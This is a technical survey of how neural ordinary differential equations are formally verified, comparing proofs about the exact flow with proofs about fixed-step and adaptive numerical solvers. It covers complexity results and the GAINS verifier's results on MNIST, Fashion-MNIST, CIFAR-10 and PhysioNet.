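The tubes from GoTube and Stochastic Lagrangian Reachability are sequences of balls or ellipsoids at chosen times, so their guarantees do not cover the times in between. Whether this gap matters depends on the model. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues note that a neural ODE that replaces layers in a classifier uses only the state at the end time, while a model of a physical system or time series may need the whole interval. NNVODE can compute the reachable set for either the end time or the whole interval.

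### Reachability tools in 2026

Recent tools handle larger systems, but they do not all certify the same object. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) introduced DiffReach, which runs on graphics processors and has two modes. The continuous-time mode encloses the flow with Taylor models and checks each step with Picard's operation. It uses linear functions to provably bound a neural network's output from above and below. The discrete-time mode encloses the outputs of a model that maps one state directly to the next, so its guarantee applies to that map.

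DiffReach took about 0.2 seconds to enclose the motion of six coupled quadrotors, with 72 state variables in total, over 100 steps. For the positions, the enclosures were on average 1.37 times as wide as the range of 100,000 sampled trajectories. The system has far more dimensions than those in the NNVODE experiments, but Shen and Chou treat quadrotor motion as a known physical equation, so the result does not show that a neural ODE of this size is as easy to enclose.

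Long time spans remain difficult. In tests of a neural quadrotor controller over longer horizons, 42% of the continuous-time runs produced infinitely large enclosures. Splitting the input set into smaller pieces reduced this to 24%. Shen and Chou also penalize large reachable sets during training, which makes the enclosures much tighter and performance only slightly worse.

In *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) address a weakness of Taylor expansions that affects smooth activation functions. The function tanh is smooth for all real numbers but becomes infinite at the imaginary points ±1.57i. Its Taylor series around zero therefore does not converge for any x farther from zero than 1.57, however many terms the verifier uses. Chebyshev polynomials, which approximate a function over a whole interval, do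 not have this limit.

For differential equations, however, Xie and Alanwar certify the map computed by the classical fourth-order Runge–Kutta method with a fixed step, rather than the exact flow. They explain that a proof about the flow would need a proven bound on the difference between the flow and this map at each step, and that covering the times within a step would need another enclosure. Their set calculations still closely resemble those of flow verifiers.

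*Proof Checking Continuous Reachability* reports soundness bugs found with a checker for Taylor-model proofs about the exact flow. The checker accepted all eight proofs extracted from Ariadne and rejected all nine from Flow* and JuliaReach. Eight of the nine rejected proofs failed the Picard check at the first step. A rejection means that the recorded steps fail to establish the enclosure, which may still be correct, but the bugs led to demonstrably wrong enclosures on other problems.

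The checker accepts only polynomial vector fields, which rules out tanh networks in their usual form. Some can be rewritten as polynomial systems by adding variables. For instance, setting y = tanh(x) turns dx/dt = −4 tanh(x) into dy/dt = −4y(1 − y²). The experiments did not include neural ODEs, and the largest system had seven state variables.

### Is the flow the right thing to certify?

A proof about the exact flow remains valid when users change the solver, tolerance or software library. If it shows that every output lies at least 0.01 inside the boundary of the safe set, any solver with a global error below 0.01 also produces safe outputs. That error bound needs a separate proof.

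The flow is also a natural choice for models of physical systems. A real pendulum moves continuously, so a prediction about it should not depend on a simulation's step size. This argument assumes that the learned flow fits the data, which it may not if the model depends on the solver used in training.

Zeqiri and colleagues object that early work on verifying neural ODEs, such as NNVODE, analyses only the equation, not the solver, and does so in extremely low dimensions. The objection about dimensions holds for NNVODE's nonlinear experiments, though newer reachability tools handle larger systems. Any proof about the flow alone still leaves out the solver, however large the system.

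The objection is strongest for image classifiers, because no physical process follows the equation and users receive the solver's label. If an adaptive solver and the flow give an image different labels, a correct proof about the flow gives the user false assurance about the deployed classifier.

For a physical model, solver error may matter less than the difference between the learned equation and the real system. Shen and Chou state that their guarantees apply to the learned dynamics, and suggest enlarging the reachable sets by calibrated bounds on the model's error. Even if the solver makes no error, a robot can leave correctly computed reachable sets if its motors or surroundings behave differently from the model.

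## How is a fixed-step solver certified, and how hard is it?

A verifier can write out all the steps of a fixed-step solver as one feedforward network and then use tools built for such networks. If the vector field f is a ReLU network, these tools can in principle settle any safety question about the solver map exactly. The network's size makes this difficult, because an exact method's running time can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs.

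### Unrolling the solver

An Euler step takes one copy of f and a connection that carries x past it. The midpoint method takes two copies per step, and the output of the first feeds into the second. K steps of an s-stage method, which evaluates f s times per step, become a network with K × s copies of f. Between the copies there are only additions and multiplications by constants, as Zeqiri and colleagues note, so bounding methods for ordinary networks still work.

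For a vector field with 50 ReLUs and a solver that takes 20 steps, the sizes are:

| Method | Copies of f | ReLUs in the unrolled network |
|---|---|---|
| Euler | 20 | 1,000 |
| Midpoint | 40 | 2,000 |
| Classical fourth-order | 80 | 4,000 |

All the copies have the same weights, so unrolling adds no parameters. The verifier still has to treat each copy's neurons separately, because each copy receives a different input. Higher-order methods are not always harder to verify, since they may need fewer steps. Five steps of the classical fourth-order method also give 1,000 ReLUs.

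Euler's method gives a residual network, and according to *Universal Approximation Constraints of Narrow ResNets*, Runge–Kutta methods correspond to multi-step versions of that architecture. Some verifiers don't accept skip connections. For these verifiers, one can carry each state variable x through a layer as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which adds two ReLUs per variable.

Implicit methods don't unroll this way. The implicit midpoint method, for example, defines k by the equation k = f(x + (h/2) k), so no finite chain of copies computes k. A verifier based on optimization can impose the equation as a constraint instead.

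A verifier can also work one step at a time instead of building the whole network first. Shen and Chou find this simpler and more efficient than enclosing a flow, because each step needs no integration.

### Why the solver map is piecewise linear

A ReLU network divides its input space into finitely many regions. Within each region, every ReLU stays either active, passing its input through, or inactive, giving zero, so the network's output is a matrix times the input plus a constant. *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (2025) calls such functions piecewise affine-linear, which most people shorten to piecewise linear. Sums and compositions of piecewise linear functions are piecewise linear, so an explicit fixed-step solver with a ReLU field has a piecewise linear solver map for any number of steps.

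The flow of the same field generally isn't piecewise linear. On a region where f(x) = Ax + b, the solution involves the matrix exponential e^(At). If a trajectory stays in that region, x(T) still depends linearly on x(0). For linear equations, Verivital's *Neural ODEs*, a documentation page for the NNV verification toolbox, lists a method based on the matrix exponential as exact and fast. But when a trajectory crosses into another region, the crossing time usually depends on x(0), so x(0) appears inside an exponential.

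A verifier of the flow can still use the regions. Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2023), in *Neural Abstractions*, replace a complicated dynamical system with a ReLU neural ODE and add a disturbance large enough to cover the proven difference between them. The result is a hybrid automaton, a system that switches between modes, each governed by a linear differential equation. They verify it with SpaceEx, a tool for such systems.

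### A claim that is true of the solver and false of the flow

Consider dx/dt = 1 − 2 ReLU(x), with inputs from 0 to 1 and T = 1. The solver is Euler's method with two steps of 1/2, and each step computes

next x = x + 1/2 − ReLU(x).

If x is not negative, x and ReLU(x) cancel and leave 0.5. The first step therefore maps every input to exactly 0.5, and the second step leaves it there.

For the flow, the equation is dx/dt = 1 − 2x as long as x is not negative, and its solution is

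x(1) = 0.5 + (x(0) − 0.5) e^(−2).

The flow's outputs range from about 0.432 to 0.568, so the claim that every output lies within 0.01 of 0.5 is false for the flow, even though it is true for the solver.

On these inputs the flow is linear, with slope e^(−2), because no trajectory crosses zero. If x(0) is between −1 and 0, the true solution rises at a rate of 1, reaches zero at time −x(0), and then approaches 0.5. Its output is 0.5 − 0.5 e^(−2(1 + x(0))), which is a curve. The solver's output is the smaller of x(0) + 1 and 0.5, which is two straight pieces. At x(0) = −0.5, the flow gives 0.316 and the solver gives 0.5.

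Even the true claim about the solver can be hard to prove with a crude method. Interval arithmetic keeps a lower and an upper bound for each quantity but ignores how the quantities depend on each other. At the start, x and ReLU(x) both lie between 0 and 1. Since interval arithmetic allows x to be 0 while ReLU(x) is 1, the first step gives a range from −0.5 to 1.5. The second step widens this to −1.5 to 2, although the only possible output is 0.5.

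Linear bound propagation keeps some of these links by bounding each neuron with linear functions of earlier ones. If the input of a ReLU is never negative, the verifier replaces ReLU(x) with x, so the two terms cancel and the verifier gets exactly 0.5. If the input lies between a negative l and a positive u, the verifier bounds the ReLU from above by the line from (l, 0) to (u, u) and from below by a line through the origin. The method loses precision because of the gap between these lines, and the losses can build up over many steps.

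### Exact methods

One exact method is mixed-integer programming, which optimizes a linear function subject to linear constraints when some of the variables must be whole numbers. *Model-Based Control with Sparse Neural Dynamics* (2023) uses a standard encoding. For a ReLU with input x between l and u and output y, it adds a variable a that is either 0 or 1, with the constraints

y ≥ x, y ≥ 0, y ≤ x − l(1 − a), y ≤ u a.

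If a = 1, the first and third constraints force y = x. If a = 0, the second and fourth force y = 0. The example has two variables like a, one for each step. The verifier then uses an optimization program to find the largest and smallest outputs, which are both 0.5 in the example.

The bounds l and u also need proofs. *Model-Based Control with Sparse Neural Dynamics* gets them by passing a dataset through the network, which is reasonable for planning a robot's movements, the paper's purpose, but not for a certificate. An input outside the dataset could push a neuron beyond these bounds, and the constraints would then exclude behaviour that can occur. Interval arithmetic gives looser bounds that are always valid.

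*Scalable Mixed-Integer Optimization with Neural Constraints via Dual Decomposition* (2025) warns that this encoding can add thousands of 0–1 variables, which makes solve time grow very rapidly for deep networks. The fourth-order solver, with 4,000 ReLUs, is in that range. A ReLU that is provably always active or always inactive needs no 0–1 variable, so the number of undecided ReLUs matters more than the total. One can also remove ReLUs from f before verification, as *Model-Based Control with Sparse Neural Dynamics* does, and still solve the problem exactly and efficiently if only a few remain. Because the 20-step fourth-order network contains 80 copies of f, removing 10 ReLUs from f removes 800 from the network.

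*Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) computes exact reachable sets for systems of the form next x = Ax + B f(x). Euler's method has this form if A is the identity matrix and B is h times the identity. A hybrid zonotope is a zonotope in which some coefficients can take only two values, so it can describe many separate pieces. Representing f takes one two-valued coefficient per ReLU, and these accumulate from step to step, so using exact sets does not avoid the growth that unrolling causes.

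*Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) describes how the verifier α,β-CROWN uses branch and bound. The verifier first computes quick bounds on the output over the whole input box. If these are too loose to prove the property, it splits the box into smaller ones and bounds the output over each separately. The property is proved once it has been proved on every piece. In the example, interval arithmetic on an input range of width w gives 0.5 ± 2w when w is at most 1/2, so 200 pieces of width 0.005 are enough to prove that the output is within 0.01 of 0.5.

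With ten state variables, cutting each one this finely would produce 200¹⁰ boxes. A verifier can instead split on the ReLUs, treating the active and inactive cases separately. Once it has fixed every ReLU, the remaining problem is linear, so the search always ends, but n undecided ReLUs can produce up to 2ⁿ cases. For tanh fields, bounding and splitting still give valid proofs, but the solver map is not piecewise linear, so splitting does not reduce the problem to a linear one.

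Verifiers for the flow have been slower to adopt splitting. According to *TNODEV* (Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel, 2026), earlier tools for neural ODEs computed only one enclosure per question. TNODEV splits the input set when the enclosure is inconclusive. Before splitting, it looks for counterexamples by solving the equation numerically from sample inputs, and it treats any unsafe result as conclusive. Such a result is conclusive for the solver that produced it, but TNODEV defines safety in terms of the exact solution. Euler's method on dx/dt = −4 tanh(x) with h = 1, for example, would produce false counterexamples for a flow that is safe.

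### NP-complete and coNP-complete

Computer scientists classify a problem by how fast the work needed to solve it grows with the length of the input. They consider an algorithm fast if its running time is at most a polynomial in that length. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time.

Deciding whether some input to an unrolled ReLU solver leads to an unsafe output is NP-complete. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) explains how to check a "yes" answer. Given a list of which ReLUs are active, the question becomes a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and a fast algorithm for any one of them would give a fast algorithm for all. Most researchers believe that none exists.

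Certifying a solver means proving the opposite, that every output is safe, and deciding whether this is true is coNP-complete. If a solver is unsafe, an input that produces an unsafe output is a short proof of that. But unless NP and coNP are equal, some safe solvers have no short proof of safety, whatever method the verifier uses.

### When the number of steps is part of the question

In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm study a ReLU network N that maps four numbers to four numbers, has at most four neurons in each layer, and runs repeatedly on its own output. They ask whether some starting state in a given region reaches a target region within a time limit. They prove that the difficulty of this question depends on how the limit is stated.

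| Limit on the number of steps | Difficulty | What this means |
|---|---|---|
| In unary, one mark per step | NP-complete | A "yes" has a proof that takes polynomial time to check |
| In binary | NEXP-complete | A "yes" has a proof, but checking it may take exponential time |
| No limit | RE-complete, so undecidable | A program can confirm every "yes", but no program always answers correctly |

A step count of one million takes a million marks to write in unary but only 20 digits in binary, so with binary the run can be exponentially longer than the description of the problem. NEXP-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, whereas for NP-complete problems this is only a conjecture.

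The unary row applies to most neural ODEs, because a deployed fixed-step solver takes a known number of steps and a verifier that unrolls them has to write out every one. The undecidable case matters only when a system may run forever.

In the proofs, the network imitates a Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. A single number stores the tape as base-4 digits, with 1 for the symbol 0 and 3 for the symbol 1. For example, the tape "10" becomes 3/4 + 1/16 = 0.8125. Numbers whose first digit is 1 lie between 0.25 and 0.5, and those whose first digit is 3 lie between 0.75 and 1. The gap between these ranges lets a continuous network read the first symbol. Multiplying by four and subtracting the first digit moves the next digit into first place.

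Verification questions usually involve boxes of inputs, and most points in a box are not valid tapes. No continuous function can map a whole box to valid tapes unless it maps every point to the same tape. Bournez and colleagues therefore use the fourth number as an error flag. The flag becomes positive when the machine reads an invalid digit and never returns to zero, and the target region contains only points where the flag is zero.

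The problem remains hard even with some tolerance. Deciding whether some output comes within δ of the target or all outputs stay more than 2δ away is NP-complete for networks with tanh or other common activation functions, at most six neurons per layer, and a time limit written in unary.

### From networks to neural ODEs

Bournez and colleagues extend all three results to discretized neural ODEs with five state variables. Their solver, Lie–Trotter splitting with a step size of 1, writes the vector field as the sum of two simpler ones, follows the exact flow of the first for the whole step, and then does the same with the second. For dx/dt = 1 − x, starting from 0, it first follows dx/dt = 1 to reach 1, and then dx/dt = −x to reach 0.368. The true solution, where both parts act at once, reaches 0.632.

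In this construction, one splitting step reproduces one layer of a network. The first flow multiplies the state by the weight matrix and adds the constants, and the second applies the activation function. The activation function has to be leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small positive constant. Ordinary ReLU sends all negative numbers to zero, and no flow can merge distinct states. Replacing ReLU with leaky ReLU is the reason for the fifth state variable. Different layers have different weights, so the vector field depends on time and changes abruptly at every whole-number time.

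The published proof has a gap here, because it does not explain how invertible steps could reproduce the network that imitates the Turing machine. Exact flows are invertible, so a splitting step can't merge states, and the lemma behind the construction therefore requires invertible weight matrices. But the network does merge states, for example when a new error overwrites different smaller values of the flag.

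A simpler argument avoids the problem for Euler's method. Given the network N and any step size h, let f(x) = (N(x) − x)/h. One Euler step from x then gives x + h f(x) = N(x). All three results therefore hold for Euler's method, with only four state variables and a vector field that doesn't depend on time.

The hard cases involve very coarse steps. An Euler step is guaranteed to be invertible when hL is below 1, but reading the tape multiplies small differences by four, so hL is at least 3 in the Euler version. Bournez and colleagues believe that the NEXP-complete and undecidable cases would disappear for networks that cannot magnify differences, but have not proved it.

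The paper also states that its theorem does not cover the continuous flow. With a step size of 1, the splitting error is large, and the exact solution need not pass through the states of the Turing machine. Whether the flow of a Lipschitz, piecewise linear vector field can simulate a Turing machine is still open, whatever the number of state variables.

### Does the hardness depend on the solver?

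Bournez and colleagues write that "the hardness ladder is unconditional on solver design". The sentence follows a remark about slow verifiers, so "solver" may mean the verification program. If so, the statement is correct, because no choice of program changes the worst-case hardness of the problem. If "solver" means the numerical solver, the statement is broader than the theorem, which covers only one splitting scheme with one step size. The Euler argument covers a second method, but it does not apply directly to the midpoint method, which evaluates f at a point that itself depends on f.

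The NP level, however, does hold for every Runge–Kutta method, and for the flow as well. Take any ReLU network N and the equations

dx/dt = 0, dy/dt = N(x), with y(0) = 0 and T = 1.

Since x never changes, y grows at a constant rate and ends at exactly N(x(0)). Every Runge–Kutta method gets the same answer at any step size. A program that decides reachability for either the flow or the solver can therefore decide it for N, so both problems are NP-hard. For explicit fixed-step solvers with ReLU fields and rational coefficients, reachability is also in NP, because a list of active ReLUs is enough to check a "yes" answer. That argument fails for the flow, which is not piecewise linear in general.

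Bournez and colleagues also suggest that this hardness explains why verifiers slow down as the integration time grows. They are more cautious when discussing networks, noting that a worst-case analysis does not by itself explain how verifiers behave on trained models. A trained field may leave most of its ReLUs undecided or almost none, and the theorems do not predict which.

### How hard is the flow to compute?

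A solver's output for one input is easy to compute, because it takes only K × s evaluations of f. Searching over all inputs is the hard part. With the flow, even a single output can be hard to compute accurately.

*Lipschitz Continuous Ordinary Differential Equations are Polynomial-Space Complete* (Kawamura, 2010) studies the problem of computing the solution of dx/dt = g(t, x), with x(0) = 0, to n binary digits, where g is Lipschitz in x and computable in polynomial time. Ko showed in 1983, by analysing Euler's method, that this needs only polynomial memory. An error of 2⁻ⁿ may require exponentially many steps, but the computer only has to remember the current state.

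PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and it contains NP. Kawamura proves that some of these solutions are PSPACE-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm can compute them unless every problem in PSPACE has one. In the construction, the digits of x(t) store the memory of a computer as it runs. The Lipschitz condition limits how strongly x can influence its own rate of change, so each digit can affect only much later digits in the next step. Kawamura shows that this restricted computation can still solve PSPACE-complete problems.

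The vector field in this proof has infinitely many pieces, one for each possible input to the computer, so it is not a finite neural network. The theorem rules out a fast general method that relies only on f being Lipschitz and easy to evaluate. It does not show that any particular neural ODE is hard to solve.

### Deciding safety up to a small error

Exact questions about flows can be undecidable for broad enough classes of problems. *δ-Decidability over the Reals* (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012) avoids this by allowing a small error δ that the user chooses. If all the variables have bounded ranges, the relaxed problem is decidable, and for formulas with Lipschitz differential equations it is PSPACE-complete. The general problem remains undecidable without the tolerance or the bounds.

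*δ-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems* (Gao, Kong and colleagues, 2014) applies this idea to safety. Its procedure returns one of two answers. "Safe" means the exact system is safe. "δ-unsafe" means the system would become unsafe if the conditions that describe it were loosened by up to δ, so the original system may still be safe. When both statements are true, the procedure may return either answer.

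Suppose the outputs of the ReLU example are safe when they are below 0.57. The flow's largest output is about 0.5677, so the flow is safe by a margin of 0.0023. With δ = 0.01, the loosened system is unsafe, and the procedure may return either answer. With δ = 0.001, even the loosened system is safe, so the only correct answer is "safe".

This tolerance does not cover a numerical solver's error, and a "safe" answer is guaranteed only for the exact flow. With δ = 0.01, the procedure may answer "safe" even though a solver that is off by 0.01 could exceed the limit.

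Gao, Kong and Clarke (2013), in *Satisfiability Modulo ODEs*, describe a practical version in the program dReal. dReal starts with boxes of possible initial and final states, discards parts that the differential equation rules out, and splits the boxes that remain. They report that it handles formulas with several hundred nonlinear differential equations. Performance depends heavily on the routine that encloses the solutions. dReach, a 2014 tool, did not finish in reasonable time on a system with only three variables because its enclosures grew uncontrollably, while Flow* enclosed the same system efficiently.

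## How can an adaptive solver be certified?

The main method, GAINS, first restricts the solver to a limited number of step sizes. A verifier can then cover every sequence of steps that any input in the set being certified might cause. Zeqiri et al. (2022) presented an early version in the workshop paper *Efficient Robustness Verification of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* and published the full method a year later.

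### Why unrolling fails

Unrolling requires a known number of steps with known sizes. An adaptive solver has neither when the input is a set. Suppose a Dormand–Prince solver tries a first step of 0.1, and err, the estimated error relative to its limit, ranges from 0.5 to 2 over the input set. Under the usual update rule, the solver accepts the step for inputs with an err of at most 1 and moves to time 0.1, where the next step can have any size from 0.09 to 0.103. For the other inputs, it stays at time 0 and tries again with a size between 0.078 and 0.09. After another step, both the time and the step size can vary continuously across the input set.

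The step sizes are coefficients in the unrolled network, so there is no single network to verify.

### A solver with three choices

GAINS replaces the update rule. Its controlled adaptive solver still compares two results of different order, but it divides each component's difference by the tolerance τ and adds up the absolute values to get a number δ. The solver then makes one of three choices:

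| Estimated error δ | What the solver does |
|---|---|
| at most α^(−p) | accepts the step and multiplies the step size by α |
| above α^(−p) and at most 1 | accepts the step and keeps the step size |
| above 1 | rejects the step and retries with the step size divided by α |

Here α is a whole number greater than 1, and p is the order of the method. The experiments use Dormand–Prince with α = 2 and p = 5, so the lower threshold is 1/32. Doubling the step multiplies the estimated error by about 32, so a step with a δ of 1/32 or less should still pass at twice the size.

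Adding up the components is stricter than averaging them. If δ is at most 1, no single component has an estimated error above τ, which was 0.005 in the experiments.

Ordinary solvers compute the size of the first step from the input. Doing so here would bring back a continuous range of step sizes, so the controlled solver does it only during training, when it keeps a running average of the sizes. After training, it uses the final average as the first step size for every input. This also removes a division that the verifier could bound only loosely.

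As usual, the solver shortens its last step to end at T. It also has a minimum step size, 0.02 in the experiments. If it can't meet the tolerance without going below this minimum, it stops checking errors and continues to T with a constant step size. Zeqiri and colleagues saw this fallback only early in training.

The new rule makes the number of possible step sequences finite, but the controlled solver's output can still jump as the input changes. In the earlier example, the solver that halves rejected steps had a jump at the input 0.8, and a controlled solver with α = 2 takes the same steps near that input.

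A controlled solver takes at most α times as many steps as an ordinary one if the ordinary one never changes its step size by more than a factor of α at once. On a one-variable test equation, the two needed similar numbers of steps for the same accuracy.

Zeqiri and colleagues also trained image classifiers with each type of solver, three times per setting. They report that the accuracies always overlap within one standard deviation, and so call the differences statistically insignificant. The rounded figures show one exception, on clean images from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. The ordinary solver scored 90.3% ± 0.4 and the controlled one 88.6% ± 1.2, which leaves a gap of 0.1 points between the ranges. Three runs are also too few to rule out a difference of a point or two.

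### The trajectory graph

With three choices at each of 20 steps, there could be about 3.5 billion sequences, but many reach the same time with the same next step size. GAINS merges these sequences in a graph whose nodes are pairs (t, h), where t is the current time and h is the size of the next step to try. Each node has a box containing every state the solver can have at that node.

To process a node, the verifier bounds both δ and the result of one solver step over the node's whole box. If the bounds on δ allow more than one choice, the graph branches. If a branch leads to an existing node, the verifier enlarges that node's box to include the new states.

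Zeqiri and colleagues illustrate this with a first step of 1/2, α = 2 and T = 1. At time 0 with step size 1/2, written (0, 1/2), δ is above the lower threshold, but its bounds lie on either side of 1. The solver may therefore accept the step and move to (1/2, 1/2), or reject it and move to (0, 1/4). The verifier continues with the node with the earliest time, breaking ties by the largest step size. Here that is (0, 1/4), where δ is below 1, so the solver accepts the step and moves to (1/4, 1/4) or, if it doubles the step size, to (1/4, 1/2).

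To complete the graph by hand, suppose that the same pattern holds throughout. Steps of 1/2 may pass or fail but never lead to doubling, while steps of 1/4 always pass and may lead to doubling. The verifier then processes the nodes in this order:

| Node (time, next step) | Possible next nodes |
|---|---|
| (0, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) or (0, 1/4) |
| (0, 1/4) | (1/4, 1/2) or (1/4, 1/4) |
| (1/4, 1/2) | (3/4, 1/4) or (1/4, 1/4) |
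| (1/4, 1/4) | (1/2, 1/2) or (1/2, 1/4) |
| (1/2, 1/2) | end, or (1/2, 1/4) |
| (1/2, 1/4) | (3/4, 1/4) |
| (3/4, 1/4) | end |

At time 3/4 only 1/4 remains, so the solver shortens any longer step to 1/4. The graph contains nine routes from start to end. Following each route separately would mean bounding 43 solver steps, but with the graph, only seven need bounding, one per node.

The processing order matters because a box must be complete before the verifier uses it. A node can be reached only from an earlier time, or from the same time with a larger step size after a rejection, so the verifier has already processed every node that leads to it.

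Merging loses some precision, since a box around two sets usually contains states that belong to neither. Branching does too, because the verifier follows each branch with the whole box, including inputs that would never take that branch. In the jump example with inputs from 0.7 to 0.802, the first step may pass or fail, so the verifier applies both one step of 0.5 and two steps of 0.25 to all the inputs. Even with exact bounds on each branch, it gets outputs from 0.427 to 0.501, while the true range is 0.4375 to 0.5. It correctly does not certify a limit of 0.49, since some true outputs exceed it.

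### What the graph costs

Since α is a whole number, the possible times lie on a regular grid. If h_min is the minimum step size, there are at most T/h_min times for each step size and about log(T/h_min)/log α step sizes. With T = 1, h_min = 0.02 and α = 2, this gives about 280 nodes.

A graph with v nodes has at most v(v − 1)/2 edges. Zeqiri and colleagues use this limit to show that the number of solver steps that must be bounded grows no faster than T² log² T, if α and h_min stay fixed. The edge limit is loose because each node has at most three successors, so a graph of 280 nodes has at most 840 edges, rather than the roughly 39,000 the formula allows.

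GAINS avoids exponential running time by giving up completeness, so it may fail to certify a safe model. Its polynomial running time is therefore consistent with the NP-hardness of certifying solvers, which also applies to controlled adaptive ones. For the equations dx/dt = 0 and dy/dt = N(x) used earlier to show hardness, every step is exact and the estimated error is zero, so adaptive steps make no difference.

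### Merging linear bounds

The verifier can bound each solver step using interval arithmetic. For tighter results, GAINS also uses linear bounds. It works backwards through the graph from the output, bounding the output by linear functions of earlier and earlier states until the bounds depend only on the input.

At a node with two successors, this gives two upper bounds on the output, one from each branch. The verifier needs a single linear function that lies above both. Finding the best one is a linear program, but the program needs a constraint for every corner of the input box, and a box in d dimensions has 2^d corners. GAINS instead rewrites the maximum of two bounds u and v as

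max(u, v) = u + ReLU(v − u).

It then replaces the ReLU with the same straight-line upper bound that verifiers use for neurons. For example, suppose u = x and v = 1 − x for x between 0 and 1. Then v − u = 1 − 2x ranges from −1 to 1, and the ReLU's upper bound on this range is 1 − x. The merged bound is x + (1 − x) = 1, which is at least as large as both u and v. The verifier can merge more than two bounds by repeating this step, and it handles lower bounds the same way.

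Zeqiri and colleagues compared the ReLU method with a linear-programming method that checks only a sample of the corners. On sets of four random bounds, linear programming was more precise in up to 75 dimensions but took roughly 100,000 times as long. In higher dimensions, the ReLU method was faster and more precise. Speed matters because certifying one image involves several hundred such merges, in up to 512 dimensions.

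The full verifier computes both interval and linear bounds for each neuron and keeps the tighter one. On Fashion-MNIST, this certified more images than either type of bound alone.

### Results on images

The image classifiers have two convolutional layers, a neural ODE layer with T = 1 and a final linear layer. The differential equation has 512 state variables, compared with at most five in NNVODE's tests on random nonlinear models.

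Zeqiri and colleagues trained these classifiers in three ways. Standard training uses clean images, and adversarial training uses images altered by a PGD attack. Certified training minimizes a mixture of the ordinary loss and an estimate of the worst loss over a box of altered images. Building the whole graph for every training image would take too long, so this estimate uses at most eight sampled routes. Certification after training always uses the whole graph.

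The table shows MNIST results for the first 1,000 test images, averaged over three runs. Each pixel may change by up to ε on a scale from 0 to 1. In each pair, the first number is the accuracy under a 200-step PGD attack. The second is the certified accuracy, the share of images for which GAINS proved that no allowed change leads to a wrong label.

| Training | Clean images | ε = 0.10 | ε = 0.15 | ε = 0.20 |
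|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8% | 23.2% / 0% | 2.5% / 0% | 0.3% / 0% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.11 | 99.2% | 95.4% / 0% | 88.3% / 0% | 59.4% / 0% |
| Certified, ε = 0.11 | 95.5% | 91.5% / 89.0% | 84.0% / 47.2% | 21.4% / 0.2% |
| Certified, ε = 0.22 | 91.8% | 88.5% / 86.8% | 86.8% / 83.7% | 84.5% / 79.7% |

The PGD attack gives an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, and the certificate gives a lower limit. For certified training at ε = 0.22, these limits are within five points of each other. For adversarial training at ε = 0.10, the true value could be anywhere from 0% to 95.4%. Either the verifier's bounds are too loose for this model or PGD misses unsafe images, which is a real possibility with an adaptive solver.

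Certified training lowers accuracy more on Fashion-MNIST. A model trained at ε = 0.16 classified 71.5% of clean images correctly, compared with 88.6% after standard training. At ε = 0.15, its accuracy was 60.1% under attack and its certified accuracy was 55.0%. GAINS again certified no images for the models with standard or adversarial training.

Zeqiri and colleagues also certified 57.1% of CIFAR-10 images at an ε of 0.001, with 60.8% accuracy on clean images. Ordinary image files store 256 brightness levels, and 0.001 is about a quarter of the gap between two adjacent levels. No other image in such a file format is that close to the original, so the result is better evidence of computational scale than of useful protection.

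### Results on medical forecasts

PhysioNet contains measurements from 8,000 patients during up to 48 hours in intensive care. The model must predict a patient's last measurement without seeing the preceding 6, 12 or 24 hours. An encoder reads the earlier measurements in reverse order, taking one Euler step between consecutive measurements. Because these steps don't depend on the measured values, there is only one route through the encoder. A second neural ODE then makes the forecast using a controlled adaptive solver.

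A forecast counts as robust if its error stays below 1.1 times the error on the clean data, plus 0.01. The table gives the average clean error, followed by the share of 400 test series that GAINS certified at ε = 0.1. For most features, this ε is a tenth of a standard deviation.

| Hours withheld | Standard training | Certified training, ε = 0.1 | Certified training, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.474, 0% | 0.511, 60.4% | 0.576, 93.1% |
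| 12 | 0.499, 0% | 0.509, 55.8% | 0.529, 80.3% |
| 24 | 0.512, 0% | 0.515, 68.0% | 0.537, 89.4% |

Accuracy fell most in the 6-hour task, although it has the shortest forecast. Zeqiri and colleagues suggest that this is because the task has more earlier measurements, and the bounds get looser with each one. The robustness criterion also sets a slightly looser limit for a less accurate model, because the limit depends on the model's own clean error.

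According to the code page of Zeqiri and colleagues, the zeros for standard training occur because certification fails with overflow errors, meaning the computed bounds grow too large for the computer to represent. With 24 hours withheld and ε = 0.05, 69.7% of these models' forecasts withstood the attack, so the zeros don't mean that the models are fragile.

### Can an attacker change the solver's steps?

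A simpler verifier might follow only the steps that the solver takes on the original image. To test whether nearby images lead to different steps, Zeqiri and colleagues used PGD attacks to push δ in the first or second step across its nearest threshold. They counted an attack as successful if the sequence of times and step sizes changed at all. The table gives the success rates on MNIST.

| Training | ε = 0.10 | ε = 0.15 | ε = 0.20 |
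|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.11 | 99.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Certified, ε = 0.11 | 73.4% | 86.3% | 95.5% |
| Certified, ε = 0.22 | 65.2% | 75.3% | 82.2% |

A successful attack changes the solver's steps but not necessarily the label. For the models with certified training at 0.22, GAINS certified 86.8% of the images at ε = 0.10, while the attack changed the steps on 65.2%. These shares add up to 152%, so for at least 52% of the images, the label is provably safe even though the steps can change. A proof that followed only the original steps would not have covered these images.

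### The case for certifying the solver

A deployed model returns the solver's output, so a proof about the solver applies to the function people use. Zeqiri and colleagues, citing Huang and colleagues, add that solver behaviour significantly affects practical robustness.

That work shows that attacks can be misleading when the solver is adaptive, which is a good reason to want a proof, but it doesn't show that the solver and the flow often give different labels. The experiments by Carrara and colleagues are more direct evidence that the solver matters, since many adversarial images lost their effect when only the tolerance changed. But those images came from an attack, and ordinary images may be much less sensitive to the tolerance.

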